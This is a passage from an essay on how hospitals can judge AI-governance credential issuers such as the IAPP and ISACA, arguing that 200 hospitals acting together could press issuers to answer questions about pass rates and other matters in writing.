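No new certifying body will have a good answer to the last question, and the hospital should not hold that against it. Refusing to disclose a pass rate is a worse sign, because every certifying body has one.

One hospital has little power to make an issuer answer the questions in writing, but 200 hospitals could agree to name only credentials whose issuers had done so. Their job advertisements would be worth more to an issuer than their fees. If each hospital bought one AIGP exam at full price, together they would spend about $160,000, roughly 0.2% of the IAPP's 2024 revenue. ISACA already spends millions on advertising, and 200 hospitals naming a credential in their job advertisements would be a kind of publicity it cannot buy.
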